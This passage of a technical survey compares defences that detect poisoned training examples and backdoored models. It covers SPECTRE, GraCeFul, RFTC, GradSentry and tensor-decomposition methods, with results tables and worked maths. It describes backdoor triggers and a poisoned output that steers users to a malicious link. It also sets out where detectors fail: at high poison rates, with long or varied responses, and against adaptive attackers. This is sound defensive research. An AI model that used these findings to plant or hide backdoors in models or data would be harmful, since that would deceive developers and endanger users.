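The defender doesn't know which examples are clean, and whitening with the covariance of all the data would give every direction a variance of 1, including $d$, which would erase the signature. SPECTRE therefore uses a robust estimator, whose result changes only slightly when a small share of the examples are bad. The theory behind the estimator assumes that the clean data are normally distributed and requires the number of examples to grow with the square of the number of features. Hayase and colleagues had 5,000 images per class and 4,096 features,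 so they first kept only the $k$ leading directions.

They also changed the score. An attacker can divide the poisoned examples into groups with different triggers, so that no single direction separates them all. If $\tilde h$ is a whitened activation and $\tilde\Sigma$ is the covariance of all the whitened data, the score is

$$\frac{\tilde h^\top Q\,\tilde h}{\operatorname{Tr}(Q)},\qquad Q=\exp\!\left(\frac{4(\tilde\Sigma-I)}{\lVert\tilde\Sigma\rVert-1}\right)$$

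where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\lVert\tilde\Sigma\rVert$ is the largest variance in any direction. This is a weighted squared distance from the centre, with more weight on directions that still have extra variance. In the worked example, $d$ gets a weight of $e^4$ (here $e$ is the mathematical constant), about 55 times that of a direction with variance 1. In one test with 500 poisoned images, using the leading direction alone left 118 of them in the data, and the weighted score left none.

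Hayase's doctoral thesis, *On Internal Interfaces in Machine Learning Systems* (2026), reprints the full results. The attacks again used CIFAR-10, with marked images of trucks labelled as deer.

| Trigger | Poisoned images | Attack success rate, no defence | After spectral signatures | After SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 500 | 94.2% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| One pixel | 250 | 89.0% | 88.0% | 0.1% |
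| One pixel | 125 | 62.7% | 83.4% | 0.0% |
| Three pixels, one per group | 500 | 99.0% | 97.0% | 0.0% |
| Faint stripes | 500 | 97.5% | 97.6% | 0.4% |

With 125 poisoned images, the older method made the attack stronger by removing clean images and leaving the poison. It also failed with 250, although Tran and colleagues had removed most or all of the poison at that number. The outcome evidently depends on details such as the trigger and the classes involved. The choice of layer also matters because, according to Hayase, a layer too early in the network lacks features that respond to the poison, and one too late mixes the poison's direction with those for ordinary images.

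SPECTRE also caught clean-label poison, removing every poisoned image in nine settings that used altered but correctly labelled photographs of deer. The older method removed all the poisoned images in two of these settings and at most one image in each of five others.

A comparison in the thesis shows the effect of robust estimation on an attack with three pixel triggers and 125 poisoned images. SPECTRE, which whitens with a robust estimate of the covariance, caught 123 of the images. Whitening with the ordinary covariance caught 37, and no whitening caught none. With the number of directions, $k$, fixed at 20 or 100, the method missed nearly all the poison in some attacks. Hayase and colleagues choose the $k$ that gives the highest average score, measured against the covariance of the examples left after removal. They use the same calculation to find the target class, and it was right for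 every attack with a success rate above 33%.

In these tests, SPECTRE removed 1.5 times as many examples as were actually poisoned. A defender wouldn't know how many were poisoned and would have to guess. Like the original method, SPECTRE removes a preset number of examples even if none are poisoned, so it can't certify a data set as clean.

SPECTRE's advantage did not hold for every attack. *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023) tested it on poison planted in small synthetic training sets that stand in for larger ones. SPECTRE separated the poison well on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, but not on CIFAR-10, and its accuracy on a third set never exceeded 50%. Researchers still use and tune the 2018 spectral signature method, and *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) does so for models of program code. However, the 2018 method's best F1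 score in *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* was 0.34.

### Adding a clustering flag to the ranking

In September 2026, Tamang (2026), in *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection*, combined the 2018 ranking with activation clustering. The first ingredient is each example's percentile rank $r$ by spectral score within its class, from 0 to 1. The second is a flag $f$, which is 1 if the example belongs to the smaller of two k-means clusters and that cluster holds no more than 35% of the class. Otherwise $f$ is 0. The fused score is

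$$g=\tfrac12 r+\tfrac12 f$$

Examples flagged by clustering score at least 0.5 and the rest score at most 0.5, so the spectral rank only determines the order within each group.

Tamang tested the rule on 4,708 small chest X-rays and on CIFAR-10, with a white square as the trigger, and trained five networks for each setting. The table gives each ranking's AUROC, which is the probability that a random poisoned example scores higher than a random clean one. A random ranking would have an AUROC of 0.5. Because all the poisoned examples are in one class, their share of that class is much higher than the poison rate.

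| Data | Poison rate | Share of target class | Spectral AUROC | Clustering recall | Fused AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays | 1% | 4% | 0.986 | 99.6% | 1.000 |
| X-rays | 5% | 16% | 0.940 | 99.8% | 0.999 |
| X-rays | 10% | 28% | 0.894 | 99.5% | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1% | 9% | 0.934 | 91.6% | 0.968 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 33% | 0.811 | 96.0% | 0.963 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 50% | 0.545 | 0.0% | 0.545 |

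The fused score did better than the spectral ranking in every setting but the last. On the X-rays, clustering alone caught nearly all the poisoned examples, and Tamang does not show that the fused score improves on it.

In the last setting, the attack succeeded 97.2% of the time and both detectors failed. Half of the target class was poisoned, so a cluster containing the poison would have exceeded the 35% limit, and the rule flagged nothing in any class. Tamang does not explain why the spectral ranking failed, but the derivation above suggests a reason. At $e=0.5$, the overall average lies halfway between the two groups. With a shift of 6, the clean examples are centred at -3 and the poisoned ones at 3, so both score 10 on average. The extra variance reaches its maximum of 9, which makes the direction easy to find, but the squared scores no longer distinguish the groups. The same effect would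 explain why the AUROC falls as the poisoned share of the class rises.

Tamang also tried a stricter rule that flags an example only if $f$ is 1 and its spectral rank is in the top 10% of its class. In one run on the X-rays with 5% poison, clustering alone caught all 235 poisoned images with no false alarms, while the stricter rule caught 145, or 61.7%. That was the most it could catch, because the top 10% of the class contained only 145 images.

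In the clean controls, clustering raised no false alarms on the X-rays. On CIFAR-10, it flagged no images for three of the five networks, but flagged 1,731 and 1,499 of the 50,000 images for the other two. The networks differed only in their random training seed, and Tamang found no explanation for why the results varied.

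## Clustering gradients and response text

Clustering a language model's activations tends to sort clean examples by subject. Wu and colleagues saw this when they plotted the last hidden states for trivia questions, 10% of which were poisoned. The clean examples formed two groups some distance apart, and so did the poisoned ones. A method that keeps only the largest cluster would discard many clean examples along with the poisoned ones.

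Researchers have since tried features that depend more on what an example would teach the model than on the example's topic. The main ones are the example's gradient, the text of its response, and how its loss changes during training.

### GraCeFul and the gradient of the output layer

Wu and colleagues' own method is called GraCeFul, short for "gradient clustering in the frequency space". It runs before fine-tuning, on the model as the developer downloaded it:

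1. For each training example, compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the output layer. This is the matrix that turns the last hidden state into a score for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the vocabulary.
2. Apply a two-dimensional discrete cosine transform, which rewrites the gradient as a mixture of waves.
3. Keep the lowest eighth of the frequencies in each dimension, which is 1/64 of the numbers.
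4. Shorten the result to 32 numbers with principal component analysis.
5. Divide the examples into two clusters by hierarchical clustering, which starts with every example in a cluster of its own and keeps merging the closest two.
6. Remove the smaller cluster.

The gradient in step 1 has a simple form. At position $t$ in the response, let $p_t$ be the list of probabilities the model gives to every token in the vocabulary. Let $e_t$ be a list with 1 for the token that actually comes next and 0 for all the others, and let $h_t$ be the last hidden state. The gradient is then

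$$G=\sum_t (p_t-e_t)\,h_t^\top$$

Suppose the vocabulary has only three tokens, "Paris", "Rome" and "click", and the model gives them probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The next token in the training response is "click", and the hidden state is (1, 2). The errors are 0.7, 0.2 and -0.9, so the rows of the gradient are (0.7, 1.4), (0.2, 0.4) and (-0.9, -1.8). Training moves the parameters in the opposite direction, which makes "click" more likely in similar contexts. If the model had given "click" a probability of 0.98, every entry in the gradient would have been close to zero.

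The gradient therefore records which tokens in the response surprise the model. If all the poisoned responses contain the same unexpected sentence, their gradients push up the same tokens, whatever the questions are about. (Influence scores also start from per-example gradients, but some of them weight the gradient by the curvature of the loss.)

For Llama-2-7B, the output layer has 32,000 rows and 4,096 columns, so each example's gradient contains about 131 million numbers. The cosine transform is a way of shortening it. For a list of $N$ numbers $x_0,\dots,x_{N-1}$, the transform is

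$$X_k=\sum_{n=0}^{N-1}x_n\cos\!\left(\frac{\pi}{N}\left(n+\tfrac12\right)k\right)$$

where a larger $k$ means a faster wave. The list (1, 1, -1, -1) changes slowly and becomes (0, 2.61, 0, -1.08). The list (1, -1, 1, -1) changes quickly and becomes (0, 1.08, 0, 2.61). Keeping only the first two results would preserve most of the first list and little of the second. GraCeFul applies the transform along both the rows and the columns, and the part it keeps has about two million numbers.

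Wu and colleagues chose this transform because earlier work had found that networks learn a backdoor faster than the ordinary task, with a bias towards low frequencies. That finding may not carry over to hidden states, because the frequencies depend on the order of the numbers, as the two lists show, and the order of the positions in a hidden state has no meaning. The transform may just be a convenient way to blend neighbouring entries. Their ablation tests vary the layer and the clustering algorithm but always include the transform, so they don't settle whether the finding applies.

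GraCeFul clusters examples by the angle between their lists of 32 numbers. Two examples that would change the model in the same direction count as close, even if one would change it more. The choice of clustering algorithm mattered little, since k-means and spectral clustering also reduced the attack success rate to zero on the trivia questions.

### Results on question answering

Wu and colleagues tested GraCeFul on four question-answering data sets. WebQA has 3,401 training questions, and FreebaseQA, NQ and CoQA have 5,000 each. Each question in NQ and CoQA comes with a passage that contains the answer. The triggers were four rare words, the sentence "I watch this 3D movie", and a pair of words in two different parts of the prompt. The poison rate was 10%. The target output was always the correct answer followed by an invitation to click a malicious link for more information.

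The table gives results on Llama-2-7B as ranges over the three triggers. The baseline is CUBE, which clusters hidden states and keeps the largest group.

| Data set | CUBE recall | CUBE F1 | GraCeFul recall | GraCeFul F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebQA | 100% | 40.0–50.4% | 87.4–89.1% | 93.3–94.3% |
| FreebaseQA | 100% | 36.3–39.1% | 100% | 100% |
| NQ | 100% | 25.3–69.9% | 98.4–99.6% | 99.2–99.8% |
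| CoQA | 100% | 30.8–33.6% | 99.6–100% | 99.8–100% |

CUBE's F1 on CoQA was about 33% because it flagged roughly half the data to catch 500 poisoned examples. Its results were also erratic. On NQ, it flagged about 930 examples when the trigger was rare words and about 3,450 when it was a sentence, although the clean questions came from the same data set.

GraCeFul made the opposite mistake on WebQA with rare words as the trigger, missing 43 of the 340 poisoned examples but flagging no clean ones. The attack still failed completely after fine-tuning on the filtered data, so 43 examples among about 3,100 were too few to plant this backdoor. The fine-tuned model answered 45.7% of ordinary questions correctly, compared with 47.2% without filtering and 38.1% after CUBE. Results on Vicuna-7B were similar.

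GraCeFul was also faster, screening CoQA in 40 minutes compared with 114 for CUBE, mainly because it needs no preliminary training run. But it needs a lot of memory to store the shortened gradients of all the examples at once.

The method depends on taking the gradient near the output. Wu and colleagues tried it with the gradients of LoRA adapters, small trainable matrices they had added to the attention layers. When they used the adapter in the last layer, the attack success rate on FreebaseQA still fell to zero. It stayed at 99.0% for rare words, 91.5% for the sentence and 60.2% for the pair of words when they used the adapter in the first layer. One likely reason is that a gradient passes back through the whole network to reach the first layer, which mixes the output error with everything the model computes about the question.

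### RFTC and the text of the responses

RFTC (Chen et al., 2025) filters responses with a reference model, then clusters them by their word weights. It doesn't need gradients or activations from the model under threat.

The filter counts the pairs of neighbouring words that a training response shares with the reference model's response. Suppose the reference model writes "the storm damaged the crops" and the training response is "the storm did some damage to the crops". Two of the seven word pairs in the training response, "the storm" and "the crops", also occur in the reference, so the score is 29 out of 100. RFTC treats a response as suspicious if its score is below 10, so this one passes.

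Now suppose an attacker adds "But this is a wrong answer" to the response. If RFTC scored the longer response as a whole, two of its 13 pairs would match the reference, for a score of 15, and it would still pass. RFTC therefore scores each sentence separately and uses the lowest score. The added sentence shares no pairs with the reference, so the example scores 0 and RFTC marks it as suspicious.

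The word weights come from TF-IDF, a standard formula. Its basic form multiplies the number of times a word occurs in a response by $\log(N/n)$, where $N$ is the number of suspicious responses and $n$ is the number that contain the word. Only the most spread-out cluster of suspicious responses goes back into the training set.

Chen and colleagues tested RFTC on CoQA and on two English-Chinese translation datasets, IWSLT2017 and WMT18, with poison rates of 1% to 5%. The triggers were rare words, pairs of interjections such as "well" and "oh", and a grammatical structure. The first two attacks each used three different planted sentences, and the grammatical attack used one. The reference model for translation had 78 million parameters, about a hundredth the size of the Llama-2-7B model they were protecting.

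RFTC caught 96 to 99.8% of the poisoned examples in all three data sets and flagged almost no clean ones. The attack success rate, which had been 80% to 99%, fell to zero.

To see what each stage contributed, Chen and colleagues ran them separately. The reference filter alone caught nearly all the poison but also flagged 11 to 15% of the clean examples. The next table shows recall for clustering with and without the filter on 10,000 examples from IWSLT2017. The figures in brackets are false-alarm rates, the share of clean examples flagged. With the filter, this rate was 0.0% throughout.

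| Trigger | Clustering alone, 1% poison | 2% | 5% | With filter, 1% poison | 2% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare words | 99.7% (23.2%) | 65.9% (0.0%) | 97.8% (0.0%) | 65.4% | 97.8% | 97.4% |
| Interjections | 67.8% (23.5%) | 33.1% (0.0%) | 97.8% (0.0%) | 98.7% | 98.7% | 97.3% |
| Grammar | 99.0% (43.8%) | 98.5% (0.0%) | 98.8% (0.0%) | 99.0% | 98.5% | 98.4% |

The low recall figures are all close to one third or two thirds, as they would be if the method put the responses with one or two of the three planted sentences in the cluster it treats as clean. The grammatical attack had only one planted sentence, and its recall never fell. RFTC's one bad result, 65.4% at the lowest poison rate, suggests that the filter makes this mistake less likely but doesn't rule it out.

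With no poison in the data, RFTC flagged 4.7% of IWSLT2017, 0.04% of WMT18 and 9.4% of CoQA. These false positive rates are higher than those on the poisoned sets, probably because RFTC flagged groups of similar clean responses in place of poisoned clusters.

GraCeFul did much worse in the same experiments, with F1 scores from 27 to 75%. On CoQA, where Wu and colleagues had measured nearly 100%, its F1 was 27 to 39%, and it flagged 17 to 21% of the clean examples. Chen and colleagues attribute the low scores partly to GraCeFul's assumption of a single trigger. But the grammatical attack on CoQA had a single output, and GraCeFul's F1 was still only 38%. That low score was due entirely to false alarms, since GraCeFul caught every poisoned example.

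RFTC's weak point is the reference model. A translation or a factual answer has only a few good versions, so a competent reference model's output will usually share some wording with a clean response, but two good poems about autumn may not share a single pair of words. For open-ended tasks, the filter would mark most of the data as suspicious. Detection would then depend almost entirely on the clustering, which had false-alarm rates of 23 to 44% at 1% poison when used alone.

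### Telltale and the path of the loss

Wan and colleagues found that ranking examples by loss works at one point in training and fails a little later. In *Try to Poison My Deep Learning Data?* (2025), Gao, Peng and colleagues instead used each example's whole sequence of losses. Their method, Telltale, records every example's loss after each epoch and discards the epochs before the model's performance levels off. A small neural network shortens each remaining sequence. A Fourier transform then describes the shortened sequence by the strength and timing of its fluctuations, and a density-based algorithm clusters the results without fixing the number of clusters in advance.

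Most of the tests used images. On text, Telltale caught 99.4% of the poisoned examples in 25,000 film reviews, with a false-alarm rate of 0.17%. On a set of 5,500 short questions, it caught 95.4%, with a false-alarm rate of 0.38%. Both text tests used small classifiers of a kind that predates today's language models.

Gao and colleagues also tested clustering algorithms that have to return two clusters. On clean photographs, k-means flagged 51% of the images and hierarchical clustering flagged 43%, while the density-based algorithm flagged 1.2%.

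Telltale is hard to use on a language model because the sequence of losses is too short. The film-review classifier trained for 50 epochs, and Telltale used the last 15 or so. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B for three epochs, and Chen and colleagues for one, so there are almost no losses to transform. A defender could record the losses several times within each epoch, but every recording requires another pass through the whole data set.

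### GradSentry and scoring each example alone

In May 2026, Zhao and colleagues challenged the use of clustering and proposed GradSentry, which scores each example independently of the others. This avoids the trouble that clustering has when poison rates are very low or very high.

Like GraCeFul, it starts with the gradient of the output layer before fine-tuning. It keeps the first eighth of the rows and of the columns, with no cosine transform, and computes the 16 largest singular values of that matrix, $\sigma_1$ to $\sigma_{16}$. The score is their normalised entropy:

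$$\bar H=-\frac{1}{\log 16}\sum_{j=1}^{16}p_j\log p_j,\qquad p_j=\frac{\sigma_j}{\sum_{l=1}^{16}\sigma_l}$$

The entropy is 0 if a single pattern accounts for the whole gradient and 1 if all 16 patterns are equally strong. For example, if there are only three singular values and we divide by $\log 3$ instead of $\log 16$, the values 8, 1 and 1 give an entropy of 0.58, and 4, 3 and 3 give 0.99. If $m$ of the 16 values are equal and the rest are zero, the entropy is $\log m/\log 16$, which is 0.5 for $m = 4$ and 0.75 for $m = 8$.

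Zhao and colleagues found that poisoned examples have higher entropy than clean ones. They argue that a clean example mostly reinforces what the model already does, while with a poisoned one, the model has to learn both the ordinary answer and the link between trigger and target output, which spreads the gradient over more directions.

To set the cut-off, GradSentry draws a smooth curve through the distribution of all the scores. If the curve has two peaks, the cut-off is the lowest point between them. If it doesn't, as may happen when there is little or no poison, the cut-off is 0.7. Although each example is scored independently, whether it is flagged therefore depends on the other examples' scores too.

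Zhao and colleagues used the same four data sets, model and target output as Wu and colleagues, and added a biblical writing style as a fourth trigger. The first four columns of numbers show results at 10% poison. The last two show how much of the data each method flagged in a clean control.

| Data set | GraCeFul recall | GraCeFul F1 | GradSentry recall | GradSentry F1 | GraCeFul, clean control | GradSentry, clean control |
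|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebQA | 88.5–89.7% | 93.9–94.6% | 100% | 69.7–73.4% | 47.5% | 10.6% |
| FreebaseQA | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99.8–99.9% | 4.3% | 0.1% |
| CoQA | 99.0–100% | 99.5–100% | 100% | 99.6–99.7% | 22.4% | 0.1% |
| NQ | 98.4–99.6% | 99.2–99.8% | 100% | 97.4–97.7% | 8.3% | 0.6% |

GradSentry never missed a poisoned example, but on WebQA it flagged many clean ones. With rare words as the trigger, it flagged about 610 examples, of which 340 were poisoned. GraCeFul flagged about 300, all of them poisoned, and missed 39. Both reduced the attack success rate to zero, so on this data set GradSentry's higher recall had no measurable benefit, and it removed about 270 clean examples. A defender might still prefer GradSentry against an attack that works with fewer poisoned examples.

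The clean controls favour GradSentry more clearly, because GraCeFul discards one of its two clusters even when there is no poison.

Zhao and colleagues then varied the poison rate from 1% to 90% and averaged the results over all the data sets and triggers. GradSentry's recall was 100% at every rate, and its average F1 was 82.4% at rates up to 5% and 98.8% at rates above 50%. At rates above 50%, GraCeFul, which discards the smaller group as CUBE does, also fell to 50% or less.

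GradSentry's lower F1 at low poisoning rates comes entirely from false alarms. At 10% poison, it flagged about 0.5% of clean examples in NQ and 9% in WebQA. If those shares held at 1% poison, its precision would be about 65% on NQ and 10% on WebQA.

The cut-off that would have given the best F1 was about 0.70 for Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral but often about 0.80 for Vicuna and Pythia, so the fallback cut-off of 0.7 would probably flag more clean examples for Vicuna and Pythia. Defenders with clean data are the most likely to need the fallback.

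GradSentry also depends on using the output layer. With several sets of parameters from the first layer, it had a recall of 100% and an F1 of 18.2%, the same scores as flagging every example when 10% are poisoned.

### Short answers with a fixed ending

In the tests by Wu and colleagues and by Zhao and colleagues, every poisoned response ended in the same sentence, which helps any method that looks for uniform output. The clean answers were also very short, averaging about five tokens, and the planted sentence adds roughly a dozen. About 70% of the terms in a poisoned example's gradient therefore come from the planted sentence. In an assistant's response of 300 tokens, that sentence would supply only about 4% of the terms, so GraCeFul would have a much weaker shared signal to detect. An attacker who varied the wording of the poisoned responses would weaken it further.

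GradSentry doesn't compare examples, so it doesn't directly need uniform output, but the short answers may explain its results in another way. Each response token contributes one term to the gradient, and a sum of $m$ such terms has at most $m$ nonzero singular values. An entropy above 0.7 requires at least seven nonzero singular values. If the loss covers only the response, as is common in fine-tuning, a six-token answer can't reach the fallback cut-off whatever it contains, but a 17-token answer easily could.

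High entropy may therefore partly reflect response length. This would fit the results on WebQA, where some clean responses are also long because many questions have several correct answers and the training responses list them all. Comparing poisoned examples with clean ones of the same length would show how much of the effect is due to the poison, but Zhao and colleagues don't report this comparison.

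Zhao and colleagues tested GradSentry against an attacker who knows how it works. This attacker added two harmless sentences to each poisoned prompt and kept only the first 50% or 70% of the correct answer before the planted sentence. GradSentry still caught every poisoned example. However, the attacker didn't change the planted sentence, which is probably the part of the response that raises the entropy most. Zhao and colleagues claim robustness only to this attack and leave open whether an attacker could write poisoned examples specifically to have low entropy.

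## Decomposing activations as a tensor

Activation clustering and spectral signatures usually examine a single layer near the output, but the effect of a trigger may be clearest in a different layer. Tensor decomposition can examine all the layers at once.

The defender arranges the activations in a three-way array, where $X_{ijk}$ is the value of feature $k$ in layer $j$ for example $i$. The model computes a separate activation for every token, so the defender has to average over the tokens or pick one, such as the last. Llama-2-7B has 32 layers with 4,096 features each, so 5,000 examples give about 655 million numbers, or 2.6 gigabytes at four bytes each. Keeping every token of 300-token examples would take 300 times as much memory.

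Averaging the activations over the layers would be simpler, but it dilutes any change that occurs in only one layer. If poison shifts the activations by 6 in one layer out of 32, the average shifts by only 0.19. Topic differences that appear in every layer don't shrink in the same way.

Flattening joins each example's 32 activations end to end into one row of 131,072 numbers. The row keeps all the data but no longer records which numbers come from the same layer or the same feature, and its length makes chance variation a bigger problem. The threshold $\sqrt{p/n}$ for the extra variance rises from 0.91 for one layer to 5.1 for the flattened row. At 5% poison, a shift of 6 in one layer adds a variance of 1.71, which would show up in that layer but not in the flattened row. Flattening helps if the shift appears in most layers, because the extra variance then grows faster than the threshold.

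### The CP decomposition

CP, short for "canonical polyadic", is one of the most popular tensor decompositions. It approximates the array with $R$ components:

$$X_{ijk}\approx\sum_{r=1}^{R}a_{ir}\,b_{jr}\,c_{kr}$$

Each component consists of three lists. The example factor $a$ gives the component's strength in each example, the layer profile $b$ gives its strength in each layer, and the feature profile $c$ gives the features it affects. CP assumes that a component has the same feature profile in every layer and the same layer profile in every example. Its pattern across layers and features therefore takes only 32 + 4,096 numbers to describe, compared with 131,072 for a direction in the flattened data.

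*Tensors for Data Mining and Data Fusion* (Papalexakis, Faloutsos and Sidiropoulos, 2016) describes the usual algorithm, alternating least squares. The algorithm starts with three sets of random lists, holds two sets fixed, and solves an ordinary least-squares problem for the third. It does the same for each of the other sets in turn, and repeats the cycle until the error stops falling. The error never rises, but the algorithm can settle on a poor solution, so it is sensible to run it from several random starts.

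### Six inputs, two layers, two features

Suppose there are six inputs, and each clean input has the value 1 for both features in both layers. The last two inputs are poisoned, which adds 3 to their second feature in the second layer only.

| Inputs | Layer 1 | Layer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 (clean) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| 5 and 6 (poisoned) | (1, 1) | (1, 4) |

Two components reproduce these numbers exactly:

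| Component | Example factor | Layer profile | Feature profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Poison | 0, 0, 0, 0, 3, 3 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |

The second example factor is 0 for the clean inputs and 3 for the poisoned ones. For input 5, the second feature in the second layer is $1\times1\times1+3\times1\times1=4$. In the first layer, the poison component contributes $3\times0\times1=0$, so the same feature is 1.

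Spectral signatures would also find the poison here, because nothing else varies. That changes if the shared component has strengths of 1, 5, 1, 5, 3 and 3 in the six inputs. Flattening the data and ranking the inputs along the main direction of variation then gives the clean inputs scores of 20.8 or 11.6 and the poisoned ones 1.3, so the poisoned inputs come last. CP still gives the poison component an example factor of 0, 0, 0, 0, 3, 3.

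The defender then has to turn the factors into one score per example. The largest factor value won't do, because it belongs to the clean inputs with a strength of 5. A better choice is to measure how unusual each value is within its own component:

$$s_i=\max_r\frac{|a_{ir}-m_r|}{d_r}$$

Here $m_r$ is the median of component $r$'s example factor and $d_r$ is the median distance from $m_r$. For the shared component, $m_r$ is 3 and $d_r$ is 2, so no input scores above 1. For the poison component, both are zero in this noiseless example. Real activations would contain some noise, and if $d_r$ were 0.1, the poisoned inputs would score about 30. A rare but harmless group of examples, such as the only ten recipes in a training set, would score just as high.

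### When the factors are unique

A matrix has many equally good factorisations. If $M=UV^\top$, then $M=(UQ)(Q^{-1}V^\top)$ for any invertible matrix $Q$, and each choice of $Q$ mixes the components differently. The singular value decomposition removes this ambiguity by requiring the components to be orthogonal, but there is no reason to expect a poison pattern to be orthogonal to the natural patterns.

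CP usually has only one solution, apart from the order and scale of the components. The best-known condition for this uses the Kruskal rank of a matrix, which *Spectral Learning on Matrices and Tensors* (2020) defines as the largest number $r$ such that every set of $r$ columns is linearly independent. If the matrices of example factors, layer profiles and feature profiles have Kruskal ranks $\kappa_A$, $\kappa_B$ and $\kappa_C$, then, as *Coupled tensor models for probability mass function estimation* (2025) sets out, the solution is unique if

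$$\kappa_A+\kappa_B+\kappa_C\ge 2R+2$$

In the toy case, all three Kruskal ranks are 2 and $R$ is 2, so both sides equal 6. If the poison had changed the second feature equally in both layers, its layer profile would have been the same as the shared component's, $\kappa_B$ would have been 1, and the two components could have been mixed as freely as in a matrix. CP can therefore separate the poison in this way only if the poison is distributed over the layers differently from the natural variation.

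The condition also applies only to exact decompositions. Real activations contain noise, so two components with nearly the same layer profile may be hard to separate.

### Tucker and the number of components

In CP, each example factor goes with one layer profile and one feature profile. The Tucker decomposition lets them combine freely:

$$X_{ijk}\approx\sum_{p,q,s}g_{pqs}\,u_{ip}\,v_{jq}\,w_{ks}$$

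The core tensor $g$ measures how strongly example factor $p$, layer profile $q$ and feature profile $s$ occur together. Tucker requires only that a few profiles are enough for each index, so it can fit data that CP cannot. It also compresses data well, but its factors aren't unique, so the poison may not correspond to any single factor. A defender could still cluster the examples' rows of factors, treating each row as a shortened activation.

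CP is the special case of Tucker in which $g_{pqs}$ is 1 when $p=q=s$ and 0 otherwise. This gives a way to check the number of components, $R$, which the defender has to choose in advance. The smallest $R$ that reproduces the array exactly is called its rank, and finding it is NP-hard in general, as *Tensor Decompositions for Signal Processing Applications From Two-way to Multiway Component Analysis* (2014) notes. In practice, people often compare the error for several values of $R$ or use a measure called core consistency. They fit CP, keep its factors, and calculate the Tucker core that fits best with them. If $\delta_{pqs}$ is the ideal core of ones and zeros, the measure is

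$$100\left(1-\frac{\sum_{p,q,s}(g_{pqs}-\delta_{pqs})^2}{R}\right)$$

With two components and a core that is ideal except for one stray entry of 0.5, the core consistency is 87.5%. A value close to 100% supports the chosen $R$, according to *Core consistency diagnosis for Block Term Decomposition in rank $(L_r, L_r, 1)$* (2023).

Rules that use the error to choose the number of components can easily leave out the poison. For 1,000 inputs like those in the first toy case, 10 of them poisoned, the squares of all the values add up to 4,150, and leaving out the poison component gives an error of at most 90, or 2.2%. A defender who added components until they explained 90% of this total would stop after the first, which is the shared component.

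### PARAFAC2 and independent vector analysis

CP's assumption of a fixed feature profile is doubtful for a neural network, because position 7 in one layer need not have the same meaning as position 7 in another. PARAFAC2 relaxes it. If $X_j$ is the table of examples by features for layer $j$, then

$$X_j\approx A\,D_j\,C_j^\top,\qquad C_j^\top C_j\ \text{the same for every } j$$

$A$ contains the example factors, as in CP. The diagonal matrix $D_j$ contains each component's strength in layer $j$, and $C_j$ contains that layer's feature profiles. *An AO-ADMM approach to constraining PARAFAC2 on all modes* (2021) explains that the profiles may be rotated or mirrored from one slice of the data to the next, but their inner products stay constant. The angle between the poison's profile and a topic's profile must therefore be the same in every layer. Backdoor training does not guarantee this, but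 PARAFAC2 has extracted meaningful patterns from data that only partly met the condition.

PARAFAC2 can also handle slices of different lengths, as *PARAFAC2-based Coupled Matrix and Tensor Factorizations with Constraints* (2024) describes. A defender could use one slice per training example, with one row per token, without cutting or padding the text.

Independent vector analysis (IVA) extends independent component analysis to several data sets at once. With each layer $j$ as a data set, the model is $X_j=S_jM_j$. Each column of $S_j$ is a source, a signal with one value per example, and $M_j$ mixes the sources into the observed features. IVA assumes that the sources within a layer are statistically independent, but that each source is related to the same-numbered source in every other layer.

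The independence assumption can fail for poisoned data. If an attacker poisons only film reviews, the poison source is zero for every other kind of text, so it depends on the source that represents film reviews.

### TEN-GUARD and the classification of whole models

In TEN-GUARD, Hossain and Oates used PARAFAC2 and IVA to classify finished models as backdoored or clean. They fed example images to every model, recorded the activations, and used random projection to make them the same size, since the models had different architectures. Each slice of the tensor holds one model's activations. They started with several layers but got better results from the last one alone, so they dropped the layer index.

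The decomposition gives each model a set of sources, and Hossain and Oates calculated how strongly the corresponding sources correlate between models. They classified a model as backdoored if it correlated significantly with at least one known backdoored model. In one test of IVA, this rule correctly flagged 19 of the 22 backdoored models and wrongly flagged 3 of the 16 clean ones.

The data included 450 small classifiers of handwritten digits and 550 larger ones trained on CIFAR-10. Half the models in each set had a backdoor triggered by a white patch, and 50 models from each set were held back for testing. The data also included 1,000 reference models and two test sets of 100 models from TrojAI, a US government programme on backdoor detection. The TrojAI models classify synthetic traffic images and have more varied triggers.

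*Advancing Security in AI Systems* (Hossain and Oates, 2024) decomposed the models' weights instead of their activations, and this time kept the layer index. Hossain and Oates used all six layers of the digit classifiers and the last 30 layers of the larger models. They combined features from PARAFAC2, IVA and a related method based only on correlations, and trained a random forest (a vote among many decision trees) on models labelled as backdoored or clean. They used core consistency to choose the number of PARAFAC2 components, which was four for image classifiers and five for object detectors.

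The table gives the share of models classified correctly. K-Arm, the strongest baseline in both papers, uses optimisation to look for a trigger.

| Models tested | TEN-GUARD with PARAFAC2 | K-Arm in the same tests | Follow-up, using weights | K-Arm in the same tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 92% | 92% | 97% | 91% |
| CIFAR-10 | 88% | 86% | – | – |
| TrojAI image classifiers | 81–87% | 81–87% | 96% | 86% |

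TEN-GUARD was about as accurate as K-Arm, with differences well within the margins of error of 4 to 12 points. PARAFAC2 did slightly better than IVA in every test. TEN-GUARD was more clearly ahead on speed, taking 178 to 241 seconds per data set with PARAFAC2, compared with 1,463 to 2,235 seconds for K-Arm.

The follow-up was more accurate than K-Arm, and it classified 96% of TrojAI's object detectors correctly, compared with 82% for the only baseline that applied to them. However, its classifier did not transfer well to unfamiliar models. Its AUROC on TrojAI's models was 0.66 when it was trained on the digit classifiers, compared with 0.96 when it was trained on TrojAI's models. In the other direction, the AUROC was 0.75.

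These results are weak evidence that the approach would work for screening training data. A defender would need something like the labelled models, and the nearest equivalent, a collection of known poisoned examples, ideally from the same attack, is rarely available.

### Recognising hostile prompts

Prompt detectors classify individual texts rather than whole models. They are designed to recognise jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety rules.

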